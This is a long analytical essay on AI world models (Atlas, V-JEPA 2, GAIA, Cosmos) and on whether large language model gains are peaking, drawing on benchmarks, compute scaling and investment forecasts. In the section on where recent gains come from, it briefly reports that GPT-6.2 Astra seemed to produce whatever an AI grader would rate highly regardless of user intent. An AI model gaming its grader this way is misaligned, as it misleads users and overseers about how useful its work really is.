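Here c is a splat's color and α its opacity, and the product Π is the share of light that gets past all the splats in front. If a red splat with opacity 0.6 sits in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel is 60 percent red, 20 percent blue (half of the remaining 40 percent), and 20 percent whatever lies behind them. The splats don't move when the viewer looks away, and there is no rollout to cause drift, so a user who turns around and turns back sees the same wall.

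TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) noted that World Labs had not disclosed Marble's architecture when it previewed the system. The best public guide to that architecture is now Marble's successor, Atlas, which World Labs introduced in September 2026 and released in November. World Labs expects Atlas to power future versions of Marble.

The technical report *Atlas* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers that represents a world as a collection of pictures, each with a camera position, a time, or both. In training, Atlas is given some views of a scene and has to generate another. It uses diffusion, which means the network learns to remove noise added to a picture. To generate a new view, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by all the earlier views. Most of the training data is ordinary images and video. A shorter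 second stage uses depth data, which records how far away each point is, to train a version of the model to output depth maps and splats.

Atlas generates new views from one photograph and estimates their geometry at the same time, according to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*. The depth estimates form a cloud of 3D points, and Atlas fills the gaps between the points to make a complete splat scene.

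Much of that scene may be invented. In an example from World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announcement, the model generated an aerial view from a single photo taken in a garden. The garden was right, but everything else was imagined. Adding a second photo corrected the cottage next to the garden, and a third corrected the main house. An imagined house is as good as a real one for a film set, but not for a robot that will work in the real house.

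The exported surfaces also have weaknesses. Physics engines need a mesh, which is a surface made of flat triangles. Marble's simplest mesh has 100,000 to 200,000 triangles, according to World Labs' documentation, and a detailed one has up to a million and can take up to an hour to generate. World Labs warns users to expect holes and floating blobs in thin structures, in transparent or reflective surfaces, and in places the input pictures didn't cover. A wine glass is thin, transparent and reflective, so it is among the worst objects to use for training a robot this way.

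Marble's main tradeoff is that its room doesn't change over time. To make a cup fall off the table, a user has to export the scene to a physics engine and specify how heavy the cup is and how slippery the table is, because the surfaces in the scene don't include that information. When World Labs launched Marble, it named interactivity as an opportunity for future models.

### V-JEPA 2: predictions without pictures

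The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is the design that Meta and AMI Labs use to predict latent representations instead of pictures. Its target is the code that an encoder would produce if it could see the missing part of a scene. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta described in a 2025 paper of that name, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The training procedure hides large patches of a clip, encodes the rest, and has a second network, the predictor, guess the codes of the hidden patches. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

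L = ‖ P(E_θ(x), Δ) − sg(E_θ̄(y)) ‖₁

- x is the visible part of the clip, and y is the whole clip.
- E is the encoder. The version with settings θ reads x, and the version with settings θ̄ reads y.
- P is the predictor, and Δ tells it where the hidden patches are.
- ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, counting only the hidden patches.
- sg, for "stop gradient", means that training does not adjust the settings inside the brackets to reduce the loss.

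Without the last item or a similar measure, the method can fail completely. Suppose an encoder turns each picture of a cup on a table into a single number, w times the cup's distance from the edge in centimeters, and the predictor is wrong by 1 cm on average. The average loss is then w. Training can reduce the loss by improving the predictions or by shrinking w. At w = 0, every picture gets the code 0, the predictor always guesses 0, and the loss is 0, but the code contains no information about the cup. Researchers call this representation collapse. It can't happen to a model that predicts the frame itself, because the frame is a fixed target.

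V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse with its two sets of encoder settings. Training adjusts θ but leaves θ̄ alone, so the encoder can't lower the loss by shrinking the target. After each step, θ̄ moves a little towards θ:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ, with m close to 1

At any moment, then, the predictor's target varies, and the encoder helps most by keeping information about the scene. The 2024 paper on the first V-JEPA, by Bardes and colleagues, gave a mathematical reason to expect this to work, but the reasoning assumes that the predictor is always optimal. A constant code would still give a loss of zero. Training avoids this outcome in practice, but the formula does not rule it out.

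Other researchers have put the protection into the loss itself. One method, VICReg, adds a penalty when the codes vary too little. If the cup's position in the example has a standard deviation of 4 cm, the codes have a standard deviation of 4w, and the loss might become

L = w + max(0, 1 − 4w)

This loss is 1 at w = 0, 0.25 at w = 0.25, and 1 at w = 1. Training settles at w = 0.25, where different positions still get different codes. VICReg also penalizes codes whose numbers all carry the same information. In late 2025, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which pushes the codes towards an evenly spread, bell-shaped cloud and needs neither the stop gradient nor the slowly moving copy.

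The version of V-JEPA 2 described so far learns from watching and takes no actions as input. To adapt it for robots, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements. This predictor takes the code of the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and outputs the code of the next frame. A person sets a task by showing the robot a picture of the goal. The robot then runs the planning loop from the previous section, scoring each movement by how close its predicted code is to the goal picture's code. It samples hundreds of possible movements, keeps the best and samples new ones around them, repeating this for several rounds before it moves.

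The weakness of the design is that nobody can watch the predictions. An engineer who wants to know why the arm missed the cup has to train another network to turn the codes back into pictures. Assran and colleagues also found the system sensitive to where the camera stood, and goal pictures are an awkward way to ask for most things. (It would be odd to have to photograph a tidy kitchen before asking for one.)

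LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is still the clearest statement of AMI Labs' programme. It proposes stacking JEPAs. The lower levels would predict fine detail a moment ahead, such as a hand closing on a cup, and the higher levels would predict coarser facts further ahead, such as the table being clear in ten minutes. Stacking is meant to reduce drift, because a plan for the next ten minutes would need only a few abstract steps. V-JEPA 2 has one level and plans very short movements, so most of the programme remains to be built.

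### GAIA and Cosmos Predict: the next few seconds as video

Wayve, a British self-driving company, builds GAIA to predict what a car's cameras will see. The first version, in 2023, worked much like Genie and LLMs. It turned about 4,700 hours of driving in London into tokens and learned to predict the next one. GAIA-2, which Wayve described in 2025, replaced the tokens with continuous codes and learned from about 25 million two-second clips of driving in Britain, the United States and Germany.

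GAIA-2 uses flow matching, a form of diffusion, and so does Cosmos Predict2.5, the version of NVIDIA's general video predictor from late 2025. (Atlas belongs to the same family, according to Rubloff.) In training, the procedure takes a compressed piece of real video x, mixes it with random noise ε, and has the network say which way the noise lies:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε

L = ‖ v(x_τ, τ, c) − (ε − x) ‖²

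The number τ runs from 0, which is clean video, to 1, which is pure noise. The direction from the video to the noise is ε − x, and v is the network's estimate of it. Everything the network can use as a guide, such as earlier frames, a text description or the car's movements, is included in c. Once the network can estimate the direction at every τ, it can start from pure noise and move in the opposite direction, step by step, to generate a new video.

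To make a prediction, GAIA-2 compresses the recent frames from up to five cameras. It also takes in the car's speed and steering over the next moments and, optionally, the weather, the country, and the positions of other vehicles. It fills the future frames with noise, removes the noise from all of them together over many passes, and decodes them. To predict further ahead, it uses the last frames it generated as the new past frames.

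A playable world must finish each frame before the next command arrives. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that generating an environment frame by frame is harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies accumulate. GAIA-2 generates a whole stretch of video at once from a known sequence of actions, so the frames can fit together better, but the user can't change the actions partway through.

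The optional conditions give engineers more control over GAIA-2's clips, but engineers need to use them carefully. If an engineer tells the model where the cyclist goes, the clip shows what that would look like but no longer predicts what the cyclist would do. There is a similar problem with the car's own actions. Most of the training clips show sensible driving, so they include few swerves into oncoming traffic, where a safety engineer most wants to trust the model. GAIA-3, which Wayve announced in December 2025 with 15 billion adjustable numbers, is meant for this kind of safety testing. It replays a recorded drive with the car on a different path.

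NVIDIA designed Cosmos Predict2.5 for a broader range of uses. It trained the model on 200 million selected video clips, then refined it with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. The same model can start from text, a single image or a piece of video. NVIDIA released versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for other companies to train further for their own robots or cars. The general model follows a text description, so strictly speaking it is closer to a video generator than to a world model. NVIDIA also offers a version trained further to take a robot's movements as input and predict their results.

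Both systems are slower than V-JEPA 2 because each clip needs many passes through a large network. They also learn to produce video that resembles real video, and the loss above has no term for the laws of physics. If a sliding cup speeds up slightly for no reason, the error in the picture may be too small for training to correct, but it would still make a robot plan a different push.

### Cosmos Transfer: realistic pictures of simulated events

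A hand-written simulator can place a thousand cups on a thousand tables and record exactly where each one is, but its images tend to look like a video game, and a robot trained only on them may perform poorly in a real kitchen. Cosmos Transfer turns those images into realistic ones while keeping the simulated events the same.

The model takes simplified versions of the simulated scene as input: the distance to every point, the outlines of objects, a map of which pixels belong to which object, or a blurred copy of the video. The user adds a text description such as "a cluttered kitchen at dusk". The output is a realistic video in which everything has the same position and movement as in the simulation.

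NVIDIA trains this model on real videos. Existing software extracts each video's outlines, depths and object maps, and the model learns to rebuild the video from them. A simulator can output depth and outlines in the same form, so the trained model can start from a simulation instead. This means NVIDIA doesn't need matching pairs of simulated and real videos for training.

The model itself is a video generator with extra branches, one for each type of input. For every frame, the system does the following:

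1. Each branch processes its own input, such as the depth map.
2. The system multiplies each branch's result by a weight, which can differ from place to place in the picture.
3. It adds the results to the signals inside the main generator as the generator removes noise.

The weights in step 2 let a developer set how much freedom the model has. If outlines are weighted heavily around a robot's gripper and lightly in the background, the gripper keeps its exact shape while the wall behind it can become brick, tile or wallpaper. One simulated grasp can then yield hundreds of training videos with different light and furniture. The simulator's records still apply to all of them because the cup's position doesn't change from one video to the next.

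This design predicts the least of the five. The simulator determines whether the cup slides or tips, so if its friction is wrong, Cosmos Transfer produces a realistic video of the wrong motion. It can therefore narrow the part of the sim-to-real gap that comes from appearance, but not the part that comes from touch, which Morgan Stanley's team considered harder. The generator can also add errors, such as a second cup on the table that isn't in the simulator's records.

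World Labs divides the work in a similar way in Marble's Chisel tool. The user lays out boxes and planes that set the structure of a room, and a text prompt controls its style.

### Should a model predict pixels or representations?

The sharpest technical disagreement in the field is between LeCun's camp, which thinks generating pictures of the future is a waste of effort, and the people who build the other four kinds. Almost nobody predicts raw pixels any more. Genie predicts tokens, and GAIA-2 and Cosmos predict compressed codes. The disagreement is over whether a system should be able to redraw the picture from its code. A generative system's decoder has to do this, so the code must keep details such as the grain of a wooden table. A JEPA doesn't redraw the picture, so its code can leave those details out.

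LeCun's original objection to predicting pixels was about uncertainty. Suppose a cup is equally likely to tip left or right. A model that minimizes its average squared error in pixels will predict a blend of the two, with a half-transparent cup on each side, an outcome that never happens. This was a serious objection to the video predictors of ten years ago, but it has much less force against diffusion models, which can draw a sharp cup tipping left on one run and right on the next.

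The stronger argument now against generating video for robot planning is the amount of computation it takes. To plan a push, a robot needs to know the cup's position, its weight and perhaps how full it is. A frame at Genie 3's resolution has 921,600 pixels, and a generator has to get all of them roughly right, including those showing leaves moving outside the window. People paying for video want that detail, but a robot has to wait while the model generates it.

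Assran and colleagues measured this wait. They had the same type of robot arm plan with V-JEPA 2 and with an earlier Cosmos model, which they had also trained on robot data. With V-JEPA 2, the robot considered 800 candidate movements in each of 10 rounds and took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, it considered a tenth as many and took four minutes per action. That is about 500 candidates a second with V-JEPA 2 and three with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 also did better at the tasks. The V-JEPA team ran the comparison, and video generators have become much faster since. But a generator that is fast enough to watch may still be too slow for planning. Each candidate covers about a quarter of a second, so a generator running in real time would need more than half an hour to imagine 8,000 of them one after another.

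Generation is expensive even without planning. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* that the start-up Odyssey needs one NVIDIA H200 chip, which costs up to $40,000, for each person using its model through its developer service.

V-JEPA 2 saves computation by predicting the code for the next frame in one pass, while generative models that work by removing noise need many. The saving doesn't come from a smaller code, since V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers to describe a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, and the picture itself contains only about 197,000. A generative model that learned to draw in a single pass would close part of the gap with V-JEPA 2 without adopting LeCun's architecture.

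The best argument for predicting pixels is that nobody knows in advance which details matter. A glint on the table is usually an unpredictable distraction, and a good JEPA will learn to ignore it. But the glint may also be the only sign of a wet patch where the cup will slide further than usual, and a model that has to reproduce it can't discard it. Pixels are also a fixed target, so a model can't make its task easier by changing what counts as the right answer. An engineer can also look at the predicted picture and spot errors, such as a cup passing through the table.

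There is also evidence that models can learn 3D geometry by learning to generate images. The Atlas team argues that "views are all you need for world modeling". Atlas trained first on images and video, then on a smaller amount of depth data. The 2D training improved its 3D predictions, and it outperformed specialist models at predicting 3D geometry. If a model can learn the shape of a room by generating images of it, the effort spent on pixels is not all wasted. Friction and weight are harder to learn this way, because two cups can look identical but weigh different amounts.

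Representations currently have the stronger case for choosing a robot's next movement, because a planner has to try many actions quickly and doesn't need images of them. But a model that can't produce images is no use for testing a self-driving system that takes camera images as input. Both camps may therefore be right about their own customers. That would be a problem for a forecast that adds the customers together, since one successful world model would not serve them all.

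### Where the kinds overlap

| Kind | Input | Output | Training task | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive world (Genie) | Text or a picture, then live commands | One frame after another | Predict the next frame's tokens (first version) | A lasting record of the world |
| 3D scene (Marble, Atlas) | Text, photos, video or rough shapes | Splats, meshes or video | Draw a scene from a new camera position (Atlas) | Events and physics |
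| Representation (V-JEPA 2) | Video, plus a robot's movements | A code for what comes next | Predict the code of hidden video | Pictures a person can check |
| Predicted video (GAIA, Cosmos Predict) | Recent frames, with text or actions | A few seconds of video | Remove noise from real video | Speed, and changes mid-clip |
| Simulation data engine (Cosmos Transfer) | A simulator's depth, outlines and object maps | Realistic video of the same events | Rebuild real video from its depth and outlines | Any prediction of events |

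Morgan Stanley's team expected these boundaries to blur, and they have. The earliest overlap is between playable worlds and stored ones. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) describes a video generator with a 3D memory that records where things are, which made the worlds more consistent over longer stretches. World Labs moved in the opposite direction in October 2025. Its *RTFM* (2025) model generates frames live on a single chip with no explicit 3D structure, although such structure had set the company apart from DeepMind.

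Atlas can either write out a scene as splats or skip them and draw only what the camera would see. In November 2026, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) demonstration began streaming these camera views to a web browser at up to 15 frames per second while the user steers. The user controls only the camera, so they can walk around the cup but can't push it. The demonstration also needs a powerful server, which World Labs admits costs more than drawing a stored scene on the user's own machine.

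Atlas can also generate a realistic view from a depth map, as Cosmos Transfer does. Rubloff describes a robotics application in which Atlas reconstructs large spaces from 24 frames of phone video each, then generates the color and depth images that a simulated robot's cameras would record there. Morgan Stanley's team filed the company behind Atlas under 3D scenes, but the model now does work that belongs under at least three of the five headings.

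## Whether gains from large language models are peaking

The first premise of the popular argument is that gains from LLMs are peaking. That could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- Test scores stop rising. New models would do no better than old ones, even on tests that still leave room for improvement.
- Each increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, buys less improvement. To check this, someone has to compare models whose training compute is public.
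- Commercial returns level off. The evidence for this is in revenue, prices and profits, and test scores matter only indirectly.
- LLMs keep improving, but not at physical tasks. This is close to the second premise, that LLMs lack something, and the next section deals with both.

One of these can happen without the others. A company could sell an unchanged model to more customers every year, and its returns would rise while its scores stayed flat. Its models could also improve quickly while competitors pushed prices so low that nobody made money.

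### Morgan Stanley's other forecast

While Jonas's team was writing about the limits of language, Stephen Byrd, Morgan Stanley's global head of thematic and sustainability research, led another team at the bank that was telling clients to expect a leap in LLMs. *'What will our kids do?'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank's analysts thought a non-linear jump in capability would become evident between April and June 2026. Lichtenberg explained a day later that they expected it because the leading American labs had accumulated an unprecedented amount of compute. By 16 April Byrd thought the jump had come. He had expected LLMs to improve strongly, but in Morgan Stanley's *Mega Themes Converge to Outperform Markets* (2026) he called what had happened "a step-change in capability".

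The bank had sounded less sure in October 2025, when it warned of a possible scaling wall, a point beyond which more compute stops producing much better models. In the March report, its researchers said the scaling laws were holding, which doesn't conflict with the earlier warning about a risk.

Byrd and Jonas contradict each other only if Jonas's team meant that LLMs had stopped improving, and the talk of a peak may have come from the press summary. Jonas's team agreed that LLMs were good at white-collar work, which is mostly what Byrd had in mind. LLMs could soon do most office work and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Byrd also treated world models as an addition to LLMs. On Morgan Stanley's podcast in April, he listed "video world models" alongside AI agents as a reason demand for compute would grow, and the April article named humanoid robotics among the areas that might benefit.

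But they have different implications for investors. If Byrd is right, LLMs have plenty of growth left, so investors don't need to turn to world models out of concern that LLMs are peaking.

### Ten times the compute for twice the capability

Byrd's forecast relied on a rule of thumb that ten times the training compute roughly doubles a model's capability. In April he described this as a clear pattern over the previous couple of years. The March report had credited the idea to an interview with Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains LLMs. Neither version defines a unit of capability, which makes the rule hard to check. Exam scores can't always serve as the unit, for example, because a model that scores 60 percent can't double its score.

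Taken literally, the rule that ten times the compute doubles capability means capability is proportional to compute to the power 0.3, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2.

| Training compute | Capability | Extra compute since the row above | Extra compute per added unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 90 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 900 | 225 |

At each step, an added unit of capability takes five times as much compute as it did at the step before. A lab that only doubles its compute gets 23 percent more capability. These are diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense, so a skeptic could also cite Byrd's rule as support.

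Byrd can still call the improvement non-linear as long as compute keeps multiplying. If a lab's compute grows tenfold every two years, its models' capability doubles every two years, which is exponential growth. If the lab instead starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit each year, capability doubles after 9 years and takes another 90 to double again. A slowdown in spending could therefore look like a peak in the technology even if ten times the compute still doubled capability.

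Training costs are also rising quickly. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an older article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the cost of training the latest models at up to $100 million and cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that it could reach $100 billion within a few years. If the price of compute stayed the same, a thousand times the money would buy eight times the capability. That might still be worth paying for, because value can grow faster than capability. A coding agent that finishes half of a job may save an engineer very little time, while one that finishes all of it replaces a day's work.

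In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a scaling law for an LLM's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Loss falls by about 11 percent when compute rises tenfold and the lab uses it efficiently. No equally firm law connects this narrow measure to what a model can do for a customer.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, gives the example of a lab that could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 40 percent of its data, or one with 200 billion parameters on 4 percent. Compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by data, so the two need about the same amount, but one may be much better. Early labs often chose badly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes an essay by the researcher Sara Hooker,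 who points out that Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion. The smaller model may have trained on more text, which would make the saving in compute smaller than the sizes suggest, but the comparison still shows that labs can improve models without making them bigger.

So each increase in compute does bring a smaller improvement, and under Byrd's rule it always has. It is harder to tell whether returns have become worse than the rule predicts, which is what hitting a wall would mean. In October 2025, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* proposed that LLMs have hit the wall if a new model costs ten times more than the last one, probably uses twenty times the compute, and isn't much better. He thought they already had. The test is sensible, but outsiders can rarely apply it because the leading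 labs seldom publish how much compute they used.

Prices, which outsiders can see, have moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. Epoch's figures show that the best models' performance quickly becomes affordable, which a customer could easily mistake for progress at the frontier. The figures cover running models rather than training them, and they don't show that the next major advance will be cheap.

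### Scores since March 2026

The best evidence on test scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, two days after Wallstreetcn's article about Jonas's report. The test consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal, model how the game responds to their actions, and plan. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with humans. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

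These games test something close to what Jonas's team said LLMs lacked, a consistent picture of an environment. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard version of the test and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the gap between those two numbers comes from the harness, the software around the model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. On the standard harness, a model carries from one move to the next only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

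The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all the same way, while the adapted one is closer to how OpenAI means customers to use the model. The rise is very large on either score, and a better harness can't explain how the standard score went from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in under six months.

In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, but it needed the adapted setup to do so, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize's table lists the same model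 at 97.72 percent because its ARC-AGI-3 column mixes the two setups. Comparing an early score from one setup with a late score from the other could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

The older ARC-AGI-2 test, which uses visual puzzles, has a longer record of scores. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warned that scores under 5 percent were mostly noise. By December 2025 the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

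Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three tests, have stopped rising. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, dating from June to November 2026, all scored 98.5 percent. The same ten range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so they differ in ability, but ARC-AGI-1 can no longer measure the difference. Someone who followed only that test could reasonably conclude that LLMs had peaked in June.

Tests with a maximum score can also make steady progress look sudden. Models that are slowly getting better at exploring may fail every game for a year, then start to win most of them within a few months, and then reach the maximum score. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore doesn't prove that the models' underlying ability jumped as sharply.

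Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, so part of the rise may come from what it could look up or calculate.

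New mathematical proofs offer evidence that doesn't depend on exams, and the models could not have copied them from their training text because nobody had written them yet. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no efficient method can even slightly beat the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis,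 the most famous open question about prime numbers, followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes the announcement of a Lean proof made with Anthropic's Claude.

If "peaking" means that scores have stopped rising, the premise is false. Byrd's forecast was much more accurate, although whether its timing was right depends on the test. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2 percent by 9 June, within the period he forecast. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still at 7.8 percent in July, and the big jump came in September.

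### How much of this comes from text

Even if all these scores are accurate, the gains from predicting text could be running out. Labs now train LLMs in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass a check more likely. Developers then give the model tools and let it work in many steps as an agent. If most of the recent improvement came from the later stages, Wallstreetcn's phrase about the "language dividend" could be correct even while LLMs were improving faster than ever.

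Quite a lot of evidence supports this. Harnesses alone can make a big difference. In July, OpenAI tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings (*How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*). The autumn's proofs were in mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked this way. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a real advance. But he expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

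Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra fit that prediction. Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. It also seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not this matched the user's intent. A model that has learned to satisfy a checker should improve fastest on tests, which also have checkers. The test scores may therefore exaggerate how much more useful the models have become.

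The argument isn't new. DeepLearning.AI's article suggested that the scaling curves might be flattening but said overall progress had not slowed, partly because agents were bringing large gains.

Nobody outside the labs can measure how much each stage contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To separate their effects, a lab would have to train two models on very different amounts of text, give both the same reinforcement learning and tools, and publish the results. The stages also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning can only reward a good attempt if the model sometimes makes one. A model that had never learned from text would almost never write a valid proof by chance.

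If pre-training has reached its limit, that supports Jonas's general idea that a system needs to learn from more than text, including from what happens when it acts. But it helps the case for world models less than it may appear to, because the labs have been adding that kind of learning to LLMs instead of replacing them. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games into what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models", keeping notes on where objects were, what each control did, and which actions to take in what order. When ARC Prize let it write and run its own code in a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened on the screen.

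Under the strict definition, programs like these are good candidates for a world model, and an LLM wrote them for its own use. The games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and are far simpler than a kitchen. ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Still, the programs show that a system built on a language model can represent at least a simple environment.

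### What LLMs earn

Byrd first looks at customers' savings to address the concern that financial gains from LLMs may have peaked even as the models improve. In the podcast, he cited a study by one of the big labs, which found that an LLM might replace about an hour and a half of a business user's work, worth $55. He put the price of a million tokens (fragments of words) at $5 and said a fairly complex task used tens of thousands of them. At 50,000 tokens, the task would cost 25 cents, so the work replaced would be worth 220 times what the customer paid.

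That leaves out the time someone spends checking the work, which could easily cost more than the tokens. It also shows only that customers gain. Sellers could raise their prices and keep more of the $55 if they had little competition, and Byrd expected them to do so because compute was scarce. With many competitors, they would have to leave most of the saving to customers.

There is some evidence that customers were already gaining. Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, reported that companies adopting AI raised their operating profit margins by 3.1 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, compared with 1.5 points for an index of companies worldwide. In North America, 30 percent of the adopters mentioned at least one measurable benefit from AI in the last quarter of 2025, up from 16 percent a year earlier. This doesn't show that AI caused the higher margins, since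 well-run companies may both adopt AI early and increase their profits for other reasons. Other analysts expected a peak of sorts. Their consensus forecast for 2027 was that the adopters' margins would grow by 0.9 points, less than the index's 1.3, though Byrd's team thought the consensus was too low.

Morgan Stanley's April article put global usage of large language models at 22.7 trillion tokens, up from 6.4 trillion in January. Usage has to grow quickly to maintain revenue because prices fall so quickly. If a company charges one-thirteenth as much for the same work a year later, it has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. Growth at the pace of early 2026 would be more than enough if it lasted a full year. Companies can also charge more for new abilities than for old ones, so revenue need not fall as fast as the price of achieving any particular score.

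By August investors worried that employers would limit how many tokens each worker could use, partly to stop "tokenmaxxing", in which workers run up their AI use to look productive. They also worried about competition from cheaper Chinese models. In Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026), Byrd replied that the average employee still used few tokens, and that lower costs would increase total demand, as more efficient steam engines once increased the demand for coal. This is a good argument for companies that sell chips and electricity, but a weaker one for companies that sell LLMs, since competition can take away their profit even as demand grows.

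The companies building data centers have the most money at stake. In the same article, Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by the five largest US technology companies would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. Assuming the equipment lasts five years, the companies would need an extra $680 billion a year after running costs to recover the total of about $3.4 trillion. Byrd said in April that his team's model of a data center's full costs, including financing, showed "excellent" returns, but he didn't give a figure. Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* that the investment is a bubble that will be expensive for society when it bursts.

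Evidence from 2026 suggests that use is rising and customers are benefiting, so it doesn't support a peak in demand. It is still unclear whether $3.4 trillion of spending will pay off, and it may not even if the models keep improving. But a poor return would be a poor reason to move money into world models, because they run on the same expensive chips and Byrd was already counting on world models to help fill the data centers.

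## Whether language models lack an understanding of the physical world

The second premise of the popular argument is that LLMs lack something that acting in the physical world requires, and that more text won't supply it. On this view, an LLM that can prove theorems may still be no help to a robot holding a cup. Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, and Lee and Keyserling of Goldman Sachs have all argued this. LeCun and Li founded companies to build the alternative, so they have a stake in the answer, although LeCun was already making the argument in 2022, long before AMI Labs existed.

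### What text leaves out

The shared argument has four steps.

1. Text describes the world but leaves out most of what the senses carry.
2. A system trained to predict text learns the descriptions and never meets the things they describe.
3. It therefore has no model of how those things behave.
4. Without such a model, it can't predict what its actions will do, so it can't act well.

LeCun supports step 1 with a calculation, which he repeated to Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. (Gamble's investment firm has a stake in AMI Labs.) A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibers, and each fiber carries about one byte a second:

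16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 115 trillion bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read.

For step 2, Lee and Keyserling use the phrase "second-order interpretation" to mean that LLMs understand the world through what people have written about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, added that an LLM can fluently explain that a dropped glass will shatter, but has no sense of the glass's weight or path. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun uses a dropped bottle to explain how much detail a useful prediction needs. He points out that people know the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, though nobody could predict every droplet.

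Li's *From Words to Worlds* (2025) calls LLMs "wordsmiths in the dark" and extends the argument to multimodal models (LLMs that also take in images, audio or video). Li blames part of the problem on the way these models usually turn their input into a one- or two-dimensional sequence, which makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago.

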